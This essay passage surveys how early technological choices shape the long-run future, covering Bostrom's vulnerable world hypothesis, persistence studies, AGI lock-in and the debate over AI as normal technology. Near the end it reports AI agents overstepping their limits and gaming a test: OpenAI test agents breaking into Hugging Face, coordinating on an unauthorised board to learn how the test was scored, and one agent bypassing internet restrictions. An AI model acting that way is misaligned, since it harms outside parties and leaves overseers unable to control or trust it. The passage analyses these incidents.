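Even a perfect estimate of past risk would cover only the technologies invented so far. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and nobody can put a ball back. He notes that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the peoples of the Americas and Tasmania, who had not invented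 them. According to the EA Forum, an early version of the idea appeared in a speech that Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but Bostrom expects that many cities would still have been destroyed. Until physicists worked it out, nobody knew that a nuclear bomb would need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make.

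The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. They also cannot reliably solve global problems together when their security is at stake. And people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

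Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output for over a decade. The damage does not have to be permanent. One war may already have met this definition. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, deaths in China's Three Kingdoms period, around the third century, amount to about 19 per cent of the people then alive, though figures that old are unreliable.

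Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could lead to it:

- Mass destruction may become too easy, as with the glass-and-metal bomb ("Type-1"). If 10 million people could build one and only one in 100,000 wanted to use it, there would be 100 attackers. A weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous if each use does more damage. A team of five who needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb might not threaten civilisation, but the same team could do so if it made a germ that killed billions.
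- Powerful states may have strong reasons to use a destructive weapon ("Type-2a"). Nuclear submarines are hard to find, so neither superpower could expect to destroy all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had more reason to strike first.
- Many people may each do a little damage that adds up to a disaster ("Type-2b"). Bostrom's example is a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that ordinary driving and heating lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming.
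- An invention may carry a hidden danger that nobody intends or expects ("Type-0"). In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. Twelve years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb got its yield badly wrong. Bostrom thinks it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

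Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Is the urn a good model?

The hypothesis is hard to test, because no amount of survival can prove that the urn contains no black ball. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that it is also hard to prove we have survived by luck. He objects, too, that inventions do not arrive at random, since engineers build each one from earlier ones. He would map the possible technologies in advance, find the dangerous ones and leave them alone, as a mechanic who knows how a car fits together can find the faulty part without replacing the whole car.

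A map could help with technologies that follow from known physics. But a complete map would have to include discoveries that nobody has made yet, which Popper argued was impossible. A mechanic doesn't face this problem, because somebody has already designed the car. Publishing the map would give would-be attackers a list of what to look for, and keeping it secret would put its makers in Szilard's position.

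The urn is also misleading because a ball's colour can change after someone draws it. Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" are cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic harm. He points out that a recipe's danger depends on its surroundings and on the order of inventions. A germ that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune, and a missile shield has different effects if it comes before the missiles. Bostrom allows for this to some extent, since what he calls a vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable. Nielsen's point makes the hypothesis less fatalistic, because societies can prepare defences before they draw the ball. He still expects people to discover recipes for ruin if research continues under present institutions, and thinks some may be almost impossible to defend against.

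Nielsen suggests that people disagree about this partly because of their training. Physicists and chemists have seen how much power can be hidden in ordinary matter, while economists have spent their careers watching people adjust to scarcity. Experience can mislead either group. The American admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives.

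### The price of Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, narrowing the range of people's motives, policing people much more effectively, and improving global governance. He expects little from the first two. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would have to work on almost everyone, since halving the number of potential mass murderers helps little if a few are enough to cause a disaster.

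That leaves policing, which would mainly stop individuals and small groups, and global governance, which would mainly prevent arms races and address shared problems such as warming. Bostrom argues that civilisation would need real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere, to protect itself against every possible black ball that individuals could use. In some cases the surveillance would have to be in place before the technology was invented. He imagines each person wearing a tag around the neck, with cameras and microphones that computers monitor continuously.

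Such a system would make many mistakes even if the people running it were honest. Suppose that one person in a million is dangerous, or 8,000 people worldwide, and that the computers wrongly flag only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. They would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every dangerous one.

A government could also use universal surveillance against opponents. People correct a government's errors by noticing them, complaining and organising, and it would let the government stop them at each step. Under a world government, critics could not flee to another country, as banned authors once did. Bostrom recognises that other considerations count against surveillance and world government, and says his argument does not settle whether they are desirable. But anyone who accepts them as insurance has to weigh the danger of a black ball, which may not exist, against the danger of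 a tyranny that might never end, without knowing how large either danger is.

Ćirković adds that repression may create the people the surveillance is meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the earth. Ćirković concludes that reducing totalitarianism would also reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. A novel is weak evidence for this, and some real cases do not fit. The cult Aum Shinrikyo grew up in democratic Japan. It tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

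Bostrom also suggests narrower measures that would restrict freedom much less. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it, and some laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. These measures would protect only against dangers that somebody has already thought of.

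## Do early differences last or fade?

A catastrophe that killed everyone would settle the long run, but most decisions about technology have much smaller effects. A country may license its printers strictly or loosely, or build its suburbs around cars or trains, and how much this matters in three hundred years depends on what people do in the meantime. Early choices will shape the long run more than adaptation does if the differences they create last, and less if people keep correcting what they inherit until most of those differences are gone. Both are possible, as the two versions of the urn showed. Economists have tried to find out which happens in practice by comparing places with different histories.

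### The slave trades and the plough

Between 1400 and 1900, traders took about 12 million people from Africa across the Atlantic, and perhaps another 6 million across the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean. In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn (2008) asked whether the countries that lost the most people are poorer today. No records list the losses by country, so he combined shipping records, which show how many captives left each part of the coast, with court and plantation papers, which give the ethnic groups of some captives. If a quarter of the captives from one port belonged to a people who lived far inland, he assigned a quarter of that port's total to the country where those people lived.

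Among 52 African countries, one that had lost ten times as many people to the slave trades as another, relative to land area, typically had an income per head about a fifth lower in 2000. Nunn found that traders took the most people from densely populated areas that had been relatively prosperous, which is evidence against the explanation that poor countries sold more captives. He also used an instrumental variable, as Dittmar did for printing, in this case each country's distance from the places that bought slaves, such as the American plantations. This gives a larger effect, with income about 40 per cent lower for the same tenfold difference.

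In a later column, *Understanding the Long-Run Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2017), Nunn calculated that without the slave trades, 72 per cent of the income gap between Africa and the rest of the world would not exist. This estimate goes well beyond the evidence, because it uses differences among African countries to infer what the whole continent would have been like with no slave trade. It is easier to believe that the slave trades lowered African incomes. Many captives were kidnapped or tricked by people they knew, and Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that members of the groups that lost the most people still trust their relatives and neighbours less.

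The second study concerns the plough. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that it had shaped ideas about what women should do. Guiding a plough takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children, while people can put down a hoe at any moment. Men therefore did most of the fieldwork where farmers used ploughs, and people came to think that women belonged at home.

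In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested this by combining anthropologists' records of how ethnic groups traditionally farmed with modern data on their descendants. Where people's ancestors had used the plough, fewer women worked outside the home, ran businesses or sat in parliament, and women's participation in the labour force was more than ten percentage points lower. Societies that already kept women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so the researchers also compared groups by which crops their land suited. Ploughing helps more with wheat and barley than with millet and sorghum, and a society's views on women do not determine its soil and climate. The results supported the simpler comparisons.

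They also looked at the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among people who grew up in the same country under the same laws, those whose ancestors had used the plough held less equal views about men and women. If the result is right, a farm tool influenced families for generations after they stopped using it, and its first users could not have foreseen this.

However, a gap between two groups can last even while both change a great deal. About a third of American women were in the labour force in 1950, and about 60 per cent were by 2000. Studies of persistence measure the gaps that remain, so they can make societies look more fixed than they are.

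### Kelly's criticism

The economist Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many findings of this kind may reflect chance geographic patterns. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, religion, income and much else, so data on 50 countries provide much less information than data on 50 unrelated cases would.

Suppose the 50 countries fall into five groups of ten neighbours, and the neighbours are identical in everything the researcher measures. She then has only five independent observations. The usual formula for the standard error treats all 50 as independent, so it gives a figure that is too small by a factor of about three, the square root of ten. Her *t*-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is therefore about three times too large. If she gets 3.8, the correct figure is about 1.2, which is below the value of 2 that researchers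 usually require as evidence of a real effect.

Real neighbours are less alike than this, so Kelly measured the problem by simulation. He generated pairs of unrelated random maps in which nearby points had similar values, as they do in real data, and tested whether one map predicted the other. A *t*-statistic beyond 3.8 turned up in one test in five, when it should have turned up in about one in 5,000. To limit false positives to the usual 5 per cent, he would have needed a threshold of about 6.

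In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for spatial trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) again suggest that spatial trends may explain the unusually large *t*-statistics in this literature.

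One good reply is that an effect that shrinks by half has not vanished, and a result that is no longer statistically significant may still be true. Another is that controls for geography can remove part of a real effect. Slave traders worked from the coast and along certain routes, so their influence would have a spatial pattern even if Nunn's account were entirely correct. Some studies also have evidence that does not come from comparing places, such as data on the children of immigrants, although people whose ancestors came from neighbouring countries have more in common than a history of ploughing.

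Kelly's criticism is still a strong reason to distrust the size of these estimates, and it means that even a very large *t*-statistic offers little reassurance. The studies make it likely that some early differences last for centuries, but they can't show how common this is, because economists who look for old influences on the present will mostly find the ones that survived.

The printing press provides a rough example of fading. Rubin estimates that cities with an early press were 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant than those without one in 1530, and 29 points more likely in 1600. If the gap had kept shrinking at that rate, about 0.8 per cent a year, it would have been only one point by 2000. The gap could close because cities without a press became Protestant later, or because Protestant cities returned to Catholicism, as some did when Catholic rulers reconquered them.

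### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney modeled these two ways a difference can disappear. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very distant future. Its critics object that nobody can predict such effects. Tarsney asked how quickly early differences would have to fade for the critics to be right.

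Suppose someone's action puts the world into a better state than it would otherwise have been in. The action stops making a difference when a later event destroys that state, or when one would have brought it about even without the action. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events, where "exogenous" means that their timing does not depend on the original choice. If they arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that the difference remains after *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

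| Events per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 500 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Years until the chance is one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically zero | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.005% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 37% | 6,931 |

If early differences fade by 1 per cent a year, planning for the year 2500 is a waste of a government's time, but if they fade by 0.01 per cent a year, what the government does now will heavily affect that year. Both rates look tiny to anyone planning for the next decade, and they would be hard to tell apart after ten years of observation.

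A difference that has already lasted a long time probably has a low rate of disappearing. If the two rates were equally likely at the start and the difference has lasted 500 years, the lower rate is now about 140 times as likely as the higher one. This is a reason to expect the effects of the slave trades to continue for some time, if Nunn is right about them, but we can infer little from it about a difference that appeared last year.

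Tarsney applied the model to a choice between two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics might instead reduce the risk of human extinction over the next thousand years. He assumed, very pessimistically, a reduction of two in a hundred trillion.

If people never leave the solar system, and life on Earth stays worth about 6 billion healthy years each year, the research adds 6 billion × 2 × 10^(−14), or 0.00012 healthy years, for every year that the difference lasts. The difference lasts 1/*r* years on average, so the total gain is about 0.00012/*r*. The total exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or fewer than one nullifying event in 80 million years. Human extinction is hard to reverse, but another intelligent species might well evolve in that time.

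The answer changes if people settle other stars. If settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, they fill a growing sphere, so the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. The chance that the early difference still matters falls exponentially, which eventually outweighs this growth, but a lot of value can accumulate first. Over much of the range, making *r* ten times lower makes the research about 10,000 times as valuable. The research beats the health programmes if *r* is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years.

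These thresholds depend heavily on the other assumptions. If the $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much value as today, then even without space settlement the research is worth more than the health programmes at any rate below 0.6 per cent a year. Tarsney also allowed for uncertainty. If space settlement has a one in a thousand chance of happening and, if it does happen, there is a one in a thousand chance that the rate is one event per million years or lower, the research is at least 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. He concluded that longtermism probably survives the objection, but perhaps only by relying on minuscule chances of enormous benefits, which many people think is a poor way to make decisions.

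Under the model, preventing extinction also seems to be a special case. Tarsney expects the effects of reforms to institutions and values to fade faster, because later people can easily undo the reforms, or make them if nobody had done so earlier. If New York's legislature had rejected its 1984 seat-belt law, the state would probably have passed one within a few years, since nearly every other state did. The early vote saved lives, but it will probably make almost no difference to New York in 2050.

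On this view, the early differences made by most choices about technology fade by default as societies adapt. But the rate at which they fade could change, and a powerful technology might itself reduce it.

### Could technology make differences permanent?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-in" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve a set of goals for millions of years or longer. AGI here means an AI system that can do practically any mental work a person can. They say that a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if people were notably uncertain before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards. This definition is slightly broader than the usual one, a state that is very hard to reverse, because it includes events that decide where a society will end up but leave it free to change along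 the way.

The philosopher William MacAskill develops the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He answers the objection that human affairs have always been in flux by comparing them to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. Friction stops a roulette wheel, so the comparison works only if something would similarly slow change in human affairs, and MacAskill proposes several candidates.

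Rulers have been unable to control the distant future partly because they die and their successors want something else. MacAskill gives the example of Stalin, who might have ruled indefinitely if he could have copied his mind into a computer and filled the police, the army and the Politburo with the copies. A government could also choose the values of the people or machines it creates, so it would not need to watch them for signs of rebellion. Individuals might alter their own minds so that no argument could change their religion or politics.

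Institutions fail too, often because officials reinterpret the rules. To prevent this, a world government with AGI could write a constitution, train a system to understand and enforce it, and put that system in charge of the police and the military. It could store copies of the system in several places and periodically restart the original to check whether the working versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court disagreed about what they meant.

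Keeping several copies makes errors much less likely. Suppose that each of three copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage between checks, and that the system follows the majority. It goes wrong only if at least two copies are damaged at once, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. With eleven copies, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. But copies protect only against independent errors, so adding more doesn't help if the constitution was badly worded or an enemy finds a flaw that all the copies share.

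Outside shocks have also overturned old orders. MacAskill thinks such shocks would become rarer if one country dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. He suggests that defence might have this advantage between star systems, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them. New inventions would stop causing upheaval if people reached "technological maturity", when they had discovered nearly everything.

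None of this has to exist at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can stay in power for 10 years and uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". As the terms get longer, the rate of what Tarsney calls nullifying events keeps falling. If each term is twice as long as the last and the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, it has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten terms, or 10,230 years. If every term were only 10 years, with the same 90 per cent chance of surviving each, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long.

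MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in how good or bad the future will be, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of this fall to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power. The timing depends on AI, and in a summary of his essay he gives a more than one-in-three chance that AI will begin to improve itself explosively within ten years.

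### Reasons for doubt

MacAskill argues that people with power will try to entrench their beliefs, and rulers have often done so. He cites the crusade that began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But such attempts can also fail, as another of his examples shows. Mary I burned Protestants to keep England Catholic, and after she died in 1558 her sister Elizabeth made it Protestant again. MacAskill would reply that Mary's attempt failed because she died.

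He concedes that every past period in which defence had the advantage ended, as when attackers learned to overcome castles. The advantage would be permanent only if nobody ever invented a better way to attack, and a ruler could not be sure of this just because inventions had become rare. Popper's argument applies here, because to know that no important discovery remained, the ruler would need to know a great deal about what there was to discover.

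A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, another posting of MacAskill's summary, doubts that a single culture could last once people had settled many stars. Messages can't travel faster than light, so they would take years or millennia to pass between distant settlements, which would presumably change in different directions. This argument is convincing for settlements of ordinary people, but less so for settlements that machines run from identical instructions. The original division of the stars could also last even if their owners' cultures changed.

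Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is thin. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The mechanisms are at least specific enough to show what lock-in would require. Someone would need to build AGI, make it reliably pursue a fixed goal, gain enough power to be safe from rivals, and want to keep things as they were. Each of these is uncertain. The last is easy to overlook, but a ruler who held power indefinitely could change her mind at any time. However, lock-in would only have to succeed once. It would also remove one of the conditions for learning from error, because a society could notice and understand a mistake it had locked in and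 still be unable to reverse it.

### Predictable afterwards, unpredictable before

Lock-in would make the far future much easier to predict, but only after it had happened. Suppose that two rival blocs are equally likely to win control of the world, and that the winner's constitution will then have a 95 per cent chance of lasting until the year 3000. A forecaster asked today whether the first bloc's constitution will be in force in 3000 can do little better than a coin toss, with an expected Brier score of about 0.25. If that bloc wins, she can say 95 per cent the next day and expect a score of about 0.05. The constitution's durability doesn't help her today because she doesn't know who will win, and that may depend on a few people and some luck.

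This is an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma, although people might still know something useful in advance. MacAskill argues that a world dictator would be more likely than most people to be cruel, so a forecaster can expect a dictatorship to go badly without knowing who the dictator would be. Predicting which of two ordinary constitutions would be better for people a thousand years from now is much harder.

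Even people who succeed in shaping the distant future may do so with little foresight. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if their country is the first to build superhuman AI and writes their liberal principles into the institutions that follow. The founders intended their constitution to last, but nobody in 1787 could have known that its influence might depend on which country built superhuman AI first.

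## Will artificial intelligence leave time to adapt?

Societies took generations to adapt to printing and cars, and people who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will allow as much time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case that it will. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform economies over decades. They leave out military AI, which they think needs separate study.

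### Four stages and what slows them down

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from research to widespread use into four stages. Invention is developing new AI methods, and innovation is developing products that use them. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process in which many people adopt it and firms, habits and laws adapt to it.

Narayanan uses programming as an example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The invention is the large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce more. The innovation is an editor in which the model writes computer code. People then adopt the editor to make simple apps. In the last stage, software might be tailored closely to each person.

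Invention is limited by the cost of hardware and because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. But Narayanan and Kapoor claim that their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still be slow.

Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences and developers cannot simulate the task well. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they practice on real roads, and their development has taken more than two decades. A hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, passed its tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis.

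Adoption takes time because people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used AI systems that generate text or images, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Diffusion is often the slowest stage. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factories gained much from the motors only after owners redesigned the buildings around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more freedom. These stages also depend on one another, since developers learn what to fix from the people who use their products. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of artificial intelligence to unfold over decades.

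### What "normal" means

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that powerful technologies usually have unpredictable social effects, because these effects come from complicated interactions between people and machines. They were replying to readers who took "normal" to mean that AI would bring no surprises. Few observers foresaw that long conversations with flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions, and the AI manipulation of elections that many people had expected had not materialised when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

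In his 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like", the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made technical predictions that turned out to be remarkably accurate, but he conceded that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. This is one person's record, but older forecasts were also more accurate about capabilities than about social effects.

### Why they prefer resilience to non-proliferation

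Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely on resilience, by which they mean preparing to limit harm whatever its source. Examples are better security for hospitals, systems for reporting accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. Most of these are adaptations as defined here. Non-proliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few actors, is capability control.

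Narayanan and Kapoor argue that non-proliferation would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build AI systems is already widespread and, as Toner also argued, the cost keeps falling. Non-proliferation could also make society more fragile. If thousands of products rely on one company's model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened with computer worms when most offices ran Microsoft Windows. Safeguards inside a model are also limited, because the model often lacks the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a persuasive email might be an advertisement or an attempt to steal a password.

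In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI really is normal. He accepted that its effects on jobs would be slow but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. Officials eventually relaxed the rules, and encryption made online banking possible.

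The reply also concedes that the slow spread of AI through the economy gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or rebuild a factory. Its case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers and whether governments prepare. It calls governments' record on preparation underwhelming, and blames this partly on how hard it has become for the American government to do anything that needs many agencies to cooperate. Even if resilience is the better policy, it may arrive too late.

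### The case for expecting much less time

Two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which a company automates its own AI research. The AI systems design better successors, which design still better ones, and by the end of 2027 the company has a system far more capable than any human. Economists and regulators have almost no part in this, because most of it happens inside the company.

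In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander and his colleagues expect such a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, not necessarily in 2027. They think it would produce systems that overcome most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both teams wrote and Asterisk published, the AI 2027 side says that progress will be continuous but will accelerate rapidly around the time AI systems automate AI research.

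Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving an AI system's design does not remove the obstacles outside it. A drug still needs a trial, and a hospital still needs to change its procedures. But in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

A third reading, *Lab vs. Life*, reduces their view to a prediction that developers have no fast route to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice to keep supervising AI when it would be cheaper to stop. The post also suggests how AI might spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around the motor, whereas a sufficiently flexible AI system might fit into a job without anyone reorganizing the work.

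### Observations that would favour one side

The speed of AI research is the most important thing to watch. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. In a small test that Kirgis and colleagues published in July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little guidance) did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had studied the questions rejected both results. So AI is doing much more of the work, but it is less clear that it can do the parts that require judgement.

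Researchers also disagree about how far AI can surpass people who have good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought chance limits everyone at both tasks. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in "AI systems out-persuade expert humans", that AI had out-argued debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers. This suggests that human persuaders were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. It does not refute their prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, since many people are happy to give to charity.

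The two sides also differ on whether AI will soon work well without being adapted to each task. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged growing evidence that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They did so in the newsletter named after their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in response to Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. They and their co-authors pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied an existing system.

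### Three speeds in 2026

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A system that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour has a time horizon of one hour. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

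METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gives very different doubling times depending on the starting year. Britain's AISI used a stricter standard, success on 80 per cent of tasks. Extrapolation greatly magnifies these differences.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| AISI, for 80 per cent success | 4.2 months | About 50-fold |
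| METR, from 2024 | 89 days | About 300-fold |

METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in May it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The best systems are therefore beyond the test's reliable range, and nobody can use it to tell whether progress has since sped up or slowed down. The tasks come mostly from software and similar work, where a computer can check the answer, so the horizon is weak evidence of how well AI could nurse patients or run a school.

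Adoption is slower. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. At that rate the share would take about 28 months to double. The comparison with METR's figures is loose, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent and a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI very little. Still, if capability doubles every four months, it quadruples in the eight months this share takes to rise by about a fifth.

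Laws are even slower, at least in Europe. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), the EU has postponed some of these duties to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. The shorter delay is 16 months, during which capability would grow 16-fold if it doubled every four months. American states have moved faster. California's law on the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, about a year after a senator introduced it, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

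Delay does less harm than these dates suggest, because older laws on medical devices, discrimination and negligence already apply to AI. The figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy quite well, since AI's capability has grown quickly while firms have changed gradually. They are less reassuring about safety, because an attacker can be better equipped than a hospital while most organisations are still learning to use what AI can do.

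### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested how quickly institutions respond when AI itself causes the harm. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from accounts by Fortune, Axios and the Associated Press.

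| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | 46 |
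| Early September | US Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation | About 60 |
| 29 September | President Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary safety accord | 80 |

Much of this looks like learning from a limited error. The victim noticed the harm within days, OpenAI traced the cause, and outsiders published an account that other companies could use. These steps came far faster than the response to lead in petrol or arsenic on apples, and they partly bear out Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that companies would shut down and redesign systems that misbehaved. In September OpenAI shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

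But OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after the victim went public. The correction was also incomplete. On 20 September, by OpenAI's account, an agent in training bypassed restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training and other work with its most capable models much more widely. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Public institutions were further behind. Eighty days after the attack, the federal government's main new measure was an unenforceable accord.

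The breach also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. These agents harmed an outside company during a test, before any customer, regulator or cautious hospital manager could slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the remedies are ordinary ones, such as giving a system no more access than it needs and monitoring what it does. They had recommended both. But the incident shows that a leading developer had not applied such remedies well enough. The world learned from the mistake because it was small. Finding the cause on the ninth day would not have helped much if the agents could have done irreversible damage by then.

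### Could institutions adapt and leave people behind?

Most people who worry about the speed of AI fear that institutions will fail to keep up. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a different danger, in which institutions adapt smoothly to AI and stop depending on people as they do so.

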